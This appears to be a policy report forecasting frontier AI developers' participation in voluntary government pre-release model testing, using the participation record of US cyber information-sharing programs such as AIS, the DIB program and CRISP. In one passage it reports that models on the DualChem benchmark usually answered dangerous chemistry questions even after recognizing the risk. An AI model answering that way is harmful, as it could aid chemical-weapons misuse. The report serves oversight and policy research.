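# Will Frontier AI Developers Take Part in Voluntary Government Model Access? A Forecast from US Cyber Information Sharing

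## What the access schemes ask of developers

Under a voluntary access scheme, a government tests an AI model with the agreement of the company that built it, and has no legal power to demand the model. Britain and the United States set up the first such schemes in 2023 and 2024. They concern a small group of frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build models at or near the highest level of capability. Officials want to find out before release whether a new model could help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon.

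Since the 1990s, the United States has similarly asked companies to voluntarily share what they know about attacks on their own networks, and auditors have recorded who joined, who contributed and who left. Forecasters could use that record as a starting point for estimating how far AI developers will take part, but they first need to know what governments ask of developers under the AI schemes.

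### What a developer hands over

The schemes seek pre-release access, meaning use of a model before the developer offers it to the public or to outside customers. Ordinary customer access would not be enough, because commercial models refuse many dangerous requests. A tester who is refused learns that the safeguards work, but learns little about what the model could do for someone who got past them. Developers therefore frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 release from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the American testers. Such a version would do more damage in the wrong hands than the one customers eventually get, so the developer has more to lose from a leak.

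The tests also explain why officials want the model and not just the developer's account of it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test that Scale AI built in partnership with the government's testers. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on it. The models were right about half the time, and the best was right about two-thirds of the time. They usually answered even when they had recognized a question as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that models cannot learn them in training, which means the developer of an unreleased model cannot run the test itself and report the score.

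Testers also need time before a launch, when delays are expensive. They need a secure place to work, which for some questions means a classified setting, because the attack methods they try may be secret. NIST's agreements with developers allow for classified testing, and evaluators from several parts of government may take part. In return, the developer gets findings about its model, which it can use to fix weaknesses before customers or criminals discover them. NIST lists voluntary product improvements among the purposes of the agreements.

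All of these can vary among developers that "gave access". One developer might provide a near-final model with its safeguards off for a month, and another a heavily filtered version for three days. Depth of access refers to how much time and technical information testers get, how few safeguards the model has, and how close it is to the version that ships.

### Three schemes, two of them American

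The older American scheme belongs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. By late October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because a September 29 executive order made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The agreements with developers predate the new name, and CAISI is still the more familiar one.

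CAISI works through a separate agreement with each developer. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, were memoranda of understanding, which state the parties' intentions and are not usually legally binding. They provided for access to major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Three more developers signed in May 2026, and the two original agreements continue under updated terms, a spokesperson told Axios for *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI's current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements and lead unclassified evaluations, focusing on demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

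By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The total includes assessments done after release, and NIST gave no breakdown, so we can't tell from it how many evaluations involved pre-release access. CAISI also evaluates models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai. It doesn't need permission to test these, because the companies publish the models' weights (the numbers that make a model work) for anyone to download.

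The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does comparable work for the British government, which launched it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It also depends on consent, since no British statute obliges developers to give it access to an unreleased model. The two institutes sometimes work together. NIST's news list includes a joint evaluation of a model before its deployment, from when both institutes still had "Safety" in their names, and a later joint exercise. This makes participation harder to count, because one developer's decision to share a single model can appear in both governments' records.

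The newest scheme is the voluntary framework that President Trump ordered on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409. It differs from CAISI's agreements in who runs it, because the order assigns its design to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and gives Commerce, acting through NIST, only a consulting role. Its main focus is also narrower, since a model's cyber capabilities determine whether the order covers it. CAISI's agreements remain in place, so a developer could give extensive access under one American scheme without taking part in the other.

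Six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with Trump in late September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Signing it does not show that a company has let the government test a model.

### The access clause of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order, published in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA determines whether a model passes the threshold after consulting other officials. In the same 60 days, the agencies also had to design a framework "through which developers would be able to" do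 three things. The wording is permissive throughout and puts no duty on anyone.

A developer may consult the government on whether a model still under development is covered. The threshold is secret, so the developer has little other way to find out. The law firm Latham & Watkins advised in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* that developers whose models have significant cyber capabilities should expect to have to ask.

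The developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", a term the order leaves undefined. Many summaries wrongly describe this as 30 days before public release. Public release usually comes after the release to partners, so the delay to the open market can exceed 30 days, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The clause sets no minimum, so a developer that gave testers two days would still comply, which is one reason to forecast depth of access separately from access itself.

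Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The list covers most of what a developer would worry about, but the order leaves the content of each requirement to the framework. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, so if an official leaked a model, the developer would have to sue under some other law or contract. Agencies are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which leaves them discretion over what to share.

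Finally, a developer may work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get a covered model early, which gives officials a say in who its first outside users are. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as candidates for AI-enabled protection.

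Section 3(c) bars officials from reading section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but it does not limit the government's powers under other laws. According to the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau used one of those powers in the same month as the order, when it restricted foreign access to a leading model by private letter and the model went offline. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a policy institute, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Judged by the order's text alone, that goes too far, since a developer that declines breaks no rule in it, but whether declining is safe in practice depends on the pressures around the order.

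The White House finalized the framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Most of what is publicly known comes from people who attended briefings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers only closed-source models, which developers keep on their own servers, and only those that are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks. Neither of those last two conditions is clearly defined. A model under review would sit in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and only a limited set of government employees could use it. Officials from several agencies would conduct the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

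That last request makes sense for testers, since a half-trained model reveals little about the finished one, but it places the review at the point where delay hurts a developer most. Smaller and open-source labs fear that the framework will entrench closed models by giving them a sort of government approval, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). In October it was still unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). If it does, taking part in the American scheme could reduce what UK AISI receives.

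### Why compare this with cyber information sharing

American cyber information sharing works roughly as follows. When a bank's security staff find malicious software on one of its machines, they record details that identify the attack, such as the internet address the software contacts, a digital fingerprint of the file and the sender of the email that carried it. They remove personal information and send these details, called indicators, to the government or to a sharing body for the banking industry. The recipient passes them on to other organizations, which can then block the same attack. No general law requires the bank to do this. Congress tried to encourage sharing through the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which offered legal protections to companies that share. The Act has the same initials as CISA, the agency created in 2018 that runs the main civilian sharing programs.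 Here, "the 2015 Act" means the law and "CISA" means the agency.

The bank resembles the AI developer in ways that ought to affect whether either takes part. Both share sensitive information. An indicator can reveal that the bank suffered a breach, and an unreleased model can reveal the developer's plans and weaknesses. Much of the benefit goes to others. The bank has already been hit, so the organizations it warns gain the most, and a hospital that patches its systems because of a model test pays the developer nothing. Both also give material to a government that might use it against them, by fining the bank or restricting the developer's sales. The institutions overlap as well. CISA and the NSA help to design the model-access framework, and the same order has them set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can voluntarily coordinate the repair of software flaws.

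There are also good reasons to doubt the comparison, and two differences need correcting for.

- **Numbers.** Cyber programs address thousands of firms, and only a handful of companies build frontier models. With five developers, one refusal moves the participation rate by 20 percentage points, so a percentage from a cyber program cannot simply carry over. Officials and journalists would also notice a single missing developer, whereas nobody notices one silent firm among thousands. That visibility should push participation up.
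- **What changes hands.** An indicator is a few lines of data, cheap to send and often stale within weeks. A model is a whole product, perhaps the most valuable thing the company owns, and reviewing it may hold up a launch. That should push participation down, or at least make it shallower.

These corrections work in opposite directions, so nobody can tell in advance whether the cyber record understates or overstates AI developers' willingness to take part. The rewards also differ, because a firm in a cyber program receives warnings based on attacks on other firms, while a developer mostly learns about its own model, which it may believe it understands better than any official does.

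### The steps of the forecast

1. Define participation and count it in Automated Indicator Sharing, CISA's machine-to-machine exchange of indicators, keeping the firms that enrolled apart from those that contributed anything.
2. Choose other cyber programs whose terms resemble model access, and take from them a base rate, meaning how often firms took part in comparable past cases.
3. Estimate how far developers will free-ride, enjoying the benefit of others' contributions while withholding their own.
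4. Check which legal protections the cyber programs offered and which of them AI developers have.
5. Score what developers have actually done since 2023, including the depth of access they gave.
6. Weigh the commercial and political pressures that could move them either way.
7. Turn the result into probabilities that later events can prove right or wrong, and work out how changes to the terms would shift them.

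## Counting participation: the record of Automated Indicator Sharing

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) started in March 2016 and is free to join. Participants connect their computers to a CISA server, receive indicators automatically, and can send their own back the same way. In 2018, AIS had 252 participants, but only nine of them sent CISA any indicators. Whether AIS is evidence that organizations take part in voluntary schemes therefore depends on whether a forecaster counts all the organizations that joined or only those that shared indicators.

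To keep such numbers apart, it helps to use a scale with five levels:

1. Eligible: the program would accept the organization.
2. Enrolled: the organization has signed up, whether or not it does anything afterwards.
3. Contributing: it has supplied what the program collects at least once in the period.
4. Contributing in depth: what it supplies is complete and timely enough for others to act on.
5. Still contributing years later.

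An organization has to pass each level to reach the next, so a program can have many participants at one level and almost none at the next. Most public information about AIS at each level comes from the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG), which audits CISA and has reviewed its information-sharing work about every two years since 2017.

### Eligible and enrolled

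AIS was open to every federal agency, every other American organization, and foreign governments and companies, according to DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020). The pool was so broad that nobody can calculate what share of eligible organizations enrolled, but that share was tiny.

The enrollment and volume figures for 2017 onward come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The contributor totals, which cover only two years, come from the 2020 review.

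| Year | Federal | Non-federal | Total enrolled | Contributors | Indicators (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | – | 0.2 |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 9 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | – | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | – | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | – | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | – | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | – | 1.1 |
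| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | – | 10.3 |

Enrollment nearly tripled in four years and then halved in one. By 2024 AIS had one more participant than in its first year.

Federal agencies had less choice about joining than companies did. In a January 2016 memorandum, the White House told them to participate actively and set aside resources for it. Despite this instruction, federal enrollment fell by 65% from its peak, from 52 to 18, the same proportion as non-federal enrollment, which fell from 252 to 87. CISA officials told DHS OIG that agencies lacked dedicated money and staff for automated sharing.

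Enrollment understates how many organizations received AIS data, because some got it through intermediaries. CISA had agreements with 15 threat-intelligence companies to make AIS easier for agencies to access, according to *Cybersecurity* (2025), a short review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The Treasury's security operations center stopped taking AIS data directly in early 2020 and got CISA's indicators through a commercial aggregator instead, according to the *Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2023), in which the intelligence community's inspector general compiled findings from seven agencies' auditors. Some of the other organizations that are no longer enrolled may have done the same.

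AIS is also only one channel. Agencies shared through email, written reports, websites and a separate intelligence-community tool as well. The same IC OIG review concluded that federal sharing improved over 2021 and 2022, when AIS volume collapsed. The AIS record is therefore evidence about how organizations behave in one voluntary program, not about whether American cyber sharing as a whole succeeded.

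### From enrolled to contributing

The contribution rate is the share of enrolled participants that contribute in a given period. Program officials gave auditors the numbers for two years:

- 2017: 2 contributors ÷ 188 participants = 1.1%
- 2018: 9 contributors ÷ 252 participants = 3.6%

DHS OIG names two federal agencies, the Department of Energy and the NSA, among the contributors for 2017 and 2018. If both contributed in each year, they were the only contributors in 2017, and none of the 155 non-federal participants sent anything. In 2018, the other seven contributors would make up 3.2% of the 219 non-federal participants. Even if all nine contributors in 2018 had been non-federal, the rate would have been only 4.1%.

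Between the two years, AIS gained 64 participants and seven contributors. CISA had adopted a recruitment plan in November 2017 and seems to have recruited mostly organizations that wanted to receive threat indicators.

No later total seems to have been published, which is a serious gap because both counts predate the peak in enrollment and the fall that followed. The later reviews do name federal contributors. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) lists four for 2019 and 2020: the Department of Energy, the NSA, the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center and the Defense Information Systems Agency. Those four were 8% of the 52 federal participants in 2020. The 2025 review also names four, with Customs and Border Protection in place of the Defense Information Systems Agency. By then CISA counted 18 agencies and three Homeland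 Security components connected to AIS, so four of 21, or 19%, were contributing.

The federal contribution rate more than doubled without any increase in the number of contributors, because so many agencies that only received indicators had left. Anyone scoring a scheme by its contribution rate should therefore check whether the number of contributors or the number of participants changed. These federal rates are also rough. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) describes the Justice Department as sharing indicators with AIS partners in 2023 and 2024, but DHS OIG does not name it as a contributor.

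The lists also give a little evidence that the few agencies that contribute tend to keep doing so. Both agencies named for 2017–2018, Energy and the NSA, were named again for 2019–2020 and 2023–2024. The Cyber Crime Center appears in the last two lists, so three of the four agencies named for 2019–2020 were contributing again in 2023–2024. But the group is very small, and cybersecurity is a large part of most of these agencies' work. Nobody outside CISA can check whether companies also keep contributing, because AIS hides the source of each indicator and CISA needs a company's consent to reveal its identity, even to other agencies.

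### How much depended on one contributor

AIS sorts indicators into three collections: one for federal agencies, a public one for all participants, and a small one for members of another CISA program. The yearly totals are the sum of all three, so an indicator that appears in two collections counts twice.

In 2022 one federal agency stopped sharing. It had "unspecified security concerns" about moving information from its own system into AIS, according to the inspector general's 2024 review, as reported in FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The auditors did not name the agency. The effect of its departure can be worked out from the totals:

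- All collections: 9,888,099 in 2021 − 809,844 in 2022 = a fall of 9,078,255
- Federal collection: 9,484,158 in 2021 − 413,834 in 2022 = a fall of 9,070,324

The federal collection accounts for 99.9% of the loss. The other two collections together fell 2%, from about 404,000 indicators to 396,000. DHS OIG later put the departed agency's contribution at about 9 million indicators, so that one departure explains nearly all of the loss.

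Two years later a single arrival reversed it. A private cybersecurity platform joined in March 2024, and total volume went from about 1 million indicators to more than 10 million. The platform supplied 89% of that year's public collection and 83% of the federal one. Removing its share gives a picture of what everyone else did:

- Public collection: 11% of 4,955,678 leaves about 545,000, against 513,915 in 2023, a rise of about 6%
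- Federal collection: 17% of 5,319,753 leaves about 904,000, against 524,899 in 2023, a rise of about 72%

The other participants contributed more, but not close to ten times more. The platform's share was about 4.4 million indicators in each collection, which suggests that these were largely the same indicators counted twice. If so, the number of distinct indicators in 2024 was probably closer to 5 million than to 10 million.

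This participant passes on data from its own customers, so one entry on the enrollment list may represent many companies. AIS is therefore somewhat broader than the participant count indicates, although those customers may have agreed to share with the government only by accepting the platform's terms.

Enrollment and volume moved in the same direction in every year except 2023, but often by very different amounts. AIS lost half its participants and 18% of its volume in 2021, then 10% of its participants and 92% of its volume in 2022. Someone who tracked only enrollment would have concluded that the main decline came in 2021 and missed the much larger fall in volume a year later.

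The volume figures are reliable enough to show swings of this size, but not much else. When DHS OIG tried to trace the 2019 and 2020 totals back to CISA's databases, the auditors received contradictory and incomplete documents and could not confirm the numbers. In 2018, a lack of staff had led CISA to shut down the dashboard that produced such reports. The 2017 total of 1,732,389 is exactly the sum of a rounded 1.4 million for the federal feed and 332,389 for the private one, even though the federal feed already included the private indicators.

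### Contributing in depth

AIS has no count of contributors that supplied useful material, so the evidence for depth of participation comes from recipients. Of the 17 participants who gave DHS OIG feedback for its 2020 review, 11 said the indicators lacked the background needed to decide what to do about them. A security team might receive an internet address with no explanation of why it was dangerous or whether attackers were still using it. Six of the 17 had to fill in the gaps from other sources, and five of the 17 called the program effective or helpful.

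The design of AIS was part of the problem. Some of the fields for context were optional or restricted, so a contributor could meet every technical requirement and still send a nearly useless indicator. In March 2022, CISA released AIS 2.0, which added more fields and a score showing whether CISA could corroborate an indicator. According to IC OIG, Commerce Department officials reported for 2023 and 2024 that many AIS indicators still lacked enough information to show whether they were relevant.

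The 2024 surge did not produce a matching increase in what the Justice and Energy Departments took in. According to the same review, the Justice Department received 184,310 indicators through AIS in 2023 and 123,172 in 2024, a fall of a third, while the Energy Department's intake rose by about half. Reported volume rose almost tenfold in the same year, by millions of indicators. IC OIG gives no reason for the difference, but filtering is one possible explanation.

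The feedback comes from small samples. In the 2020 review, 17 of the 44 participants that auditors approached responded, and the 2022 review drew on interviews with eight organizations. In the latest review, auditors asked 135 participants and heard from 10, or 7.4%. All 10 were private, and none of the 25 federal agencies asked responded. The private participants found AIS useful, but people who answer an auditor's survey about a free service are probably more satisfied than people who ignore it. The list of 135 was also longer than the 105 participants enrolled in 2024, so it may have included organizations that had already left.

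### Testing the auditors' explanations against the timing

The inspector general's reports attribute AIS's troubles mainly to too little outreach, too few staff, data without context, and technical obstacles. All four problems were real, but not all of them fit the timing of changes in participation.

The 2024 review attributed the fall in enrollment to weak outreach. CISA had no strategy to recruit and keep contributors, and in May 2022 it stopped promoting AIS without explanation, as described in The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. At least one major organization found out about the program only through its own research. But enrollment had already dropped from 304 in 2020 to 150 in 2021, so the pause in promotion can explain at most 62 of the 216 participants that AIS lost between its 2020 peak and its 2023 low. DHS OIG had also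 called for better outreach in November 2017, when enrollment was climbing quickly.

Staffing has a similar problem. AIS had no dedicated staff in 2017 or 2018. Its manager had other duties, and the share of her time she spent on AIS fell from 50% to 20%, yet enrollment rose by a third over the same period. Two contractor positions ended in August 2021 when their funding ran out. The timing fits, but the loss of two jobs is unlikely to account for 154 departures. Understaffing better explains why so few participants contributed. Some had asked for training in how to send indicators back to CISA, and there was hardly anyone to give it.

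Auditors reported in 2017, when enrollment was rising, that the shared data lacked context, and Commerce officials still complained of this for 2023 and 2024. Because the problem was there throughout, it can't explain why participants left in one particular year, though it may explain why they saw little reason to stay. The same is true of some companies' worries about regulators and antitrust law, which Justice Department officials reported for both 2021–2022 and 2023–2024.

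Technical obstacles are a fairly plausible explanation for the drop in enrollment from 135 to 88 in 2023. Smaller agencies and companies could describe an attack in an email but could not convert it into the format that AIS required. CISA launched the new version of AIS in March 2022 and shut down the old one in May 2023, which would have disconnected participants that had not switched. The auditors do not link the drop to the shutdown, but its timing fits the shutdown better than it fits the pause in outreach.

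None of the four explains why enrollment halved in 2021. Some of the drop may have been a correction of the records rather than members leaving. The 2022 review gives two different counts of federal participants, 52 and 36, and FedScoop reported that CISA's information about participants was inaccurate. If CISA had removed inactive members from its list in 2021, enrollment would have fallen sharply while volume barely changed, which is roughly what happened. The same would have happened if real members that never contributed had left, and the published figures can't separate the two.

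Of the auditors' explanations, the one for the fall in volume fits the timing best. An agency that had supplied around nine-tenths of the indicators stopped because it was worried about the security of the transfer, and more advertising would not have changed that. For schemes in which developers would hand over unreleased models, this worry is probably more instructive than the other explanations the auditors listed.

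### The same scale for model access

The five levels carry over to pre-release testing, with models in place of indicators:

| Level | In AIS | In model access |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | Almost any organization | A frontier developer with a major model to release |
| Enrolled | Accepted the terms of use | Signed an agreement |
| Contributing | Sent an indicator that year | Supplied a model before release |
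| Contributing in depth | Gave enough context to act on | Gave enough time, information and reduced safeguards for a serious test of a near-final model |
| Still contributing | Contributed in later years | Did the same for each major model |

An AI developer decides whether to take part each time it launches a model, so the forecast needs to count models as well as companies. Suppose five developers release ten major models in a year. All five have signed agreements, four supply at least one model before release, seven of the ten models reach testers in time, and testers get deep enough access to four models. Participation could then be reported as 100%, 80%, 70% or 40%, depending on the measure.

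Some rules for counting follow from the AIS record. Evaluations of models that are already public should not count, since anyone can run them, and a joint British and American evaluation should count as one contribution by the developer. The list of eligible models must come from public releases, because the threshold for a covered frontier model is secret. A forecaster should also note which developer is missing. If there are five developers and the one with the most capable model drops out, four still take part, but testers lose access to the model they most needed to see. AIS similarly lost most of its indicators while keeping most of its members.

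The forecast should not use the 3.6% from 2018 as the chance that a developer supplies a model. Companies that joined AIS received other organizations' data for free even if they never sent any, so enrolling was worthwhile by itself. A developer that signs an access agreement and then withholds its models gets much less, and is easy to spot. The share of signatories that supply models should therefore be higher than the share of AIS participants that contributed data. Participation is likely to fall more later on the scale, when a developer decides how much access to give and whether to give it again for the next model.

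## Choosing comparable cyber programs

AIS is open, free and anonymous, but several other American cyber programs have terms closer to those of model access. Some have admitted only companies with security clearances, at least one charges a fee, and in a few the government examines a company's network. Uptake also varied widely. About one in twelve eligible defense contractors joined one program, while the utilities in another serve more than nine in ten American electricity customers.

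### Defense contractors

The Defense Department opened its Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity program (the DIB program) in 2012. A contractor that notices an attack can send the details to analysts at the department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3), who study them, remove the contractor's name and warn the other members. Members also receive government intelligence, including classified warnings if they have the right clearances, and can talk to the analysts directly. Sending information through the program is voluntary. But defense contracts separately require companies to report incidents that affect sensitive defense information, so many members would have to deal with DC3 after a serious breach anyway.

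The department has widened eligibility twice. At first, only contractors that held a clearance and could store classified material were allowed to join, and there were about 2,650 of them. In 2015 it admitted all cleared contractors, roughly 8,500 at the time and 12,000 by 2022. The Department of Defense (2024) then dropped the clearance requirement in a rule that took effect in April 2024, and estimated that this made up to 80,000 contractors eligible. About 1,000 companies were members when it issued the rule:

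- Share of the 12,000 cleared contractors: 1,000 ÷ 12,000 = 8.3%
- Share of the 80,000 contractors eligible under the new rule: 1,000 ÷ 80,000 = 1.3%

The cost of joining hardly explains why eleven in twelve cleared contractors stayed out. The Department of Defense estimates that an application takes about $36 of staff time. A member that sent five reports a year and attended four day-long meetings would spend about $4,600 more, three-quarters of it on the meetings. Members also needed a digital certificate for encrypted communication, which cost about $175 a year. The paperwork is modest too. An applicant needs an active defense contract that involves sensitive information and a US citizen to act for it, and signs a standard agreement and nondisclosure forms, according to the department's *DoD's Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program* (2024).

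The 2024 rule is especially useful here because it included a forecast. The department assumed that membership would grow each year by 1% of the eligible population, or 800 companies, and reach 2,580 in the second year. *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program* (Host, 2026) reported that the program had 1,300 members in May 2026, just over two years after the rule took effect. That was 320 more than the department's starting figure of 980, while the forecast was for 1,600 more, so growth fell short by four-fifths. DC3 had briefly stopped admitting contractors, which explains some of the shortfall but probably not all of it.

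The department's own application figures pointed to slower growth. It received 266 applications in 2022, and 45% came from companies that were not yet eligible:

- Eligible companies: about 146 applications ÷ 12,000 = 1.2%
- Companies that became eligible in 2024: about 120 applications ÷ 68,000 = 0.2%

The 0.2% figure understates interest among companies outside the program, which had less reason to apply because DC3 would have turned them down. Even so, the department applied the growth rate of cleared contractors to a much larger group that had shown far less interest. Assuming another 266 members a year would have given about 1,510 after two years, much closer to the actual number. Anyone forecasting model access could make the same mistake by applying the leading developers' participation rate to smaller labs.

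It is unclear how many DIB members contribute. The rule's cost estimate predicts 8,900 voluntary reports in the first year, but that number is the expected membership multiplied by an assumed five reports each, not a count of reports members actually sent.

DC3 also helps run a program that resembles model testing more than any exchange of indicators does. Under the Defense Industrial Base Vulnerability Disclosure Program, a contractor lets vetted outside researchers search its internet-facing systems for weaknesses, then fixes what they find. According to DC3's *DIB-Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the program is free, keeps companies anonymous and offers "Support, NOT tattle". Defense Daily's *Defense Industrial Base Cyber Vulnerability Pilot Program Saw Participation, DoD Says* reports that a one-year pilot began in April 2021 with 14 companies and grew to 41. The number of systems open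 to testing rose from 141 to 348, but the average per company fell from about 10 to about 8.5, either because the later companies offered a smaller share of their systems or because they were smaller.

Those 41 companies took less risk than an AI developer would. Criminals can already probe internet-facing systems, so letting a friendly researcher probe them reveals little that was hidden. The testing also doesn't delay a product launch. The pilot is therefore good evidence that companies will accept outside testing when they keep control of the results, but weaker evidence that they will hand over something secret.

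### Electric utilities

Many American industries have their own information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). *Testimony of Michael Ball* (Ball, 2025) reports that the electricity industry's center, E-ISAC, has more than 1,900 member and partner organizations, and that its members account for over 85% of the electricity meters in North America. Ball runs E-ISAC and was asking Congress to support its programs, so the testimony presents them favorably.

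E-ISAC also manages the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) with the Department of Energy. A utility that joins CRISP pays a fee and installs a device that collects data from its computer network. Analysts, including some at the department's national laboratories, search the data for signs of an intruder and use government intelligence to interpret them. They tell the utility what they found and help it respond. The utility keeps ownership of the data, according to E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* (2026).

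Oil and gas companies can also join CRISP. Because the device collects the data, a member contributes by staying connected. No employee has to decide to send anything, which removes the step at which most AIS participants stopped.

Members also hear about some threats early. CRISP began reporting on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, to its members in October 2022, seven months before Microsoft and CISA publicly identified the group. Utilities outside the program get some of the benefit too, because E-ISAC shares indicators from CRISP on its member website, but they don't get analysis of their own networks.

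CRISP's uptake looks low as a share of utilities but high as a share of the people they serve. Behr (2016), in *DOE seeks to offer cyberthreat-sharing defenses to small utilities*, reported that several dozen large utilities had joined and that they served three-quarters of the American population. They made up only a few percent of all utilities. More than a thousand smaller utilities lacked the money or skills to use the program fully. By late 2025, CRISP's participants covered more than 90% of US customers, according to Ball.

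Utilities also help each other directly restore computer systems after a serious attack, through the Cyber Mutual Assistance program, much as they lend each other repair crews after storms. According to the industry's coordinating council, the ESCC, the program has more than 190 participants, which serve over 85% of US electricity and gas customers.

### CISA's other programs and the multi-state center

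Companies in CISA's Cyber Information Sharing and Collaboration Program (CISCP) exchange information with the agency about threats, incidents and weaknesses. They sign a cooperative research and development agreement, which is more like CAISI's arrangements with developers than AIS's standard terms of use are. But there is no membership figure for CISCP. DHS OIG gives only the number of indicators in the program's feed, which fell from about 13,800 in 2023 to 6,151 in 2024. Because the feed also includes CISA's own bulletins, the fall doesn't show that companies lost interest.

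Through Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, CISA supplied classified indicators for detecting and blocking attacks on the organizations it protected, and asked for little in return. In 2023 it shared 2,315 classified indicators with what officials called a small number of infrastructure partners. It closed the service that December after concluding that the assumed successes of classified indicators did not justify their technology and staff costs.

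The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA set up in 2021, brings companies and agencies together to plan defenses. It also works through industry groups. Energy companies, for example, meet officials regularly in classified and unclassified settings to discuss threats such as those from Russia's war in Ukraine. Government testers would like a similarly close working relationship with AI developers, but we lack the counts of members and contributors needed to calculate a base rate from the collaborative.

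The Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments, began charging for membership after its federal funding ended in 2025. It could have provided the best test of how price affects participation, but this report lacks membership counts from before and after the change. Comparing them would show how many members valued the service enough to pay.

| Program | Eligible | Enrolled | Contributing | Cost of joining | What a participant receives |
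|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIB program | 12,000 (2022); up to 80,000 (2024) | About 1,000 (2024); 1,300 (2026) | Missing | About $36 of staff time, plus a certificate | Warnings, some classified; analysts' help; free security services |
| DIB vulnerability pilot | Missing | 14, rising to 41 (2021–22) | All, by allowing tests | Free | Weaknesses found in its own systems |
| CRISP | Over 1,000 utilities (2016) | Several dozen (2016); current count missing | All, through a device | A fee, amount missing | Analysis of its own network data; warnings, some classified |
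| E-ISAC | Missing | Over 1,900, including partners (2025) | Missing | Missing | Warnings, analysis, training and exercises |
| Cyber Mutual Assistance | Missing | Over 190 | Missing | Missing | Help from other utilities after an attack |
| CISCP | Missing | Missing | Missing | A research agreement; any fee missing | Indicators and exchanges with CISA |
| Enhanced Cybersecurity Services | Missing | "Small number" (2023) | Little asked of members | Missing | Protection using classified indicators |
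| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Joint planning and bulletins |
| Multi-State ISAC | Missing | Missing, before and after federal funding | Missing | A fee since funding ended | Warnings and security services |

The contributing column is the emptiest. The two programs with a clear answer are those in which joining and contributing are the same act.

### Which terms went with higher uptake

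The programs differ most clearly in whether they send everyone the same warnings or tell each company about its own security. CRISP and the vulnerability pilot do the latter, but only for companies that open their networks or systems to inspection. CRISP signed up most of the large utilities, and the pilot nearly tripled in a year. E-ISAC offers a similar exchange for physical security. Members that send in records of break-ins and vandalism every week or month receive a comparison with other utilities and an assessment of their own risks. If E-ISAC published how many members take part, the figure would be a good test of reciprocity.

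The DIB program complicates this picture because it also offers services tailored to individual companies. DC3 will have researchers probe a member's public systems, and DC3's *DIB Support and Resources* lists free monitoring of a company's network traffic. Its director told Host that 95% of its threat data can't be found in commercial sources. All of this was available to a growing number of contractors, but most didn't join. Tailored analysis may help attract companies that already take security seriously, but it hasn't been enough to persuade the rest.

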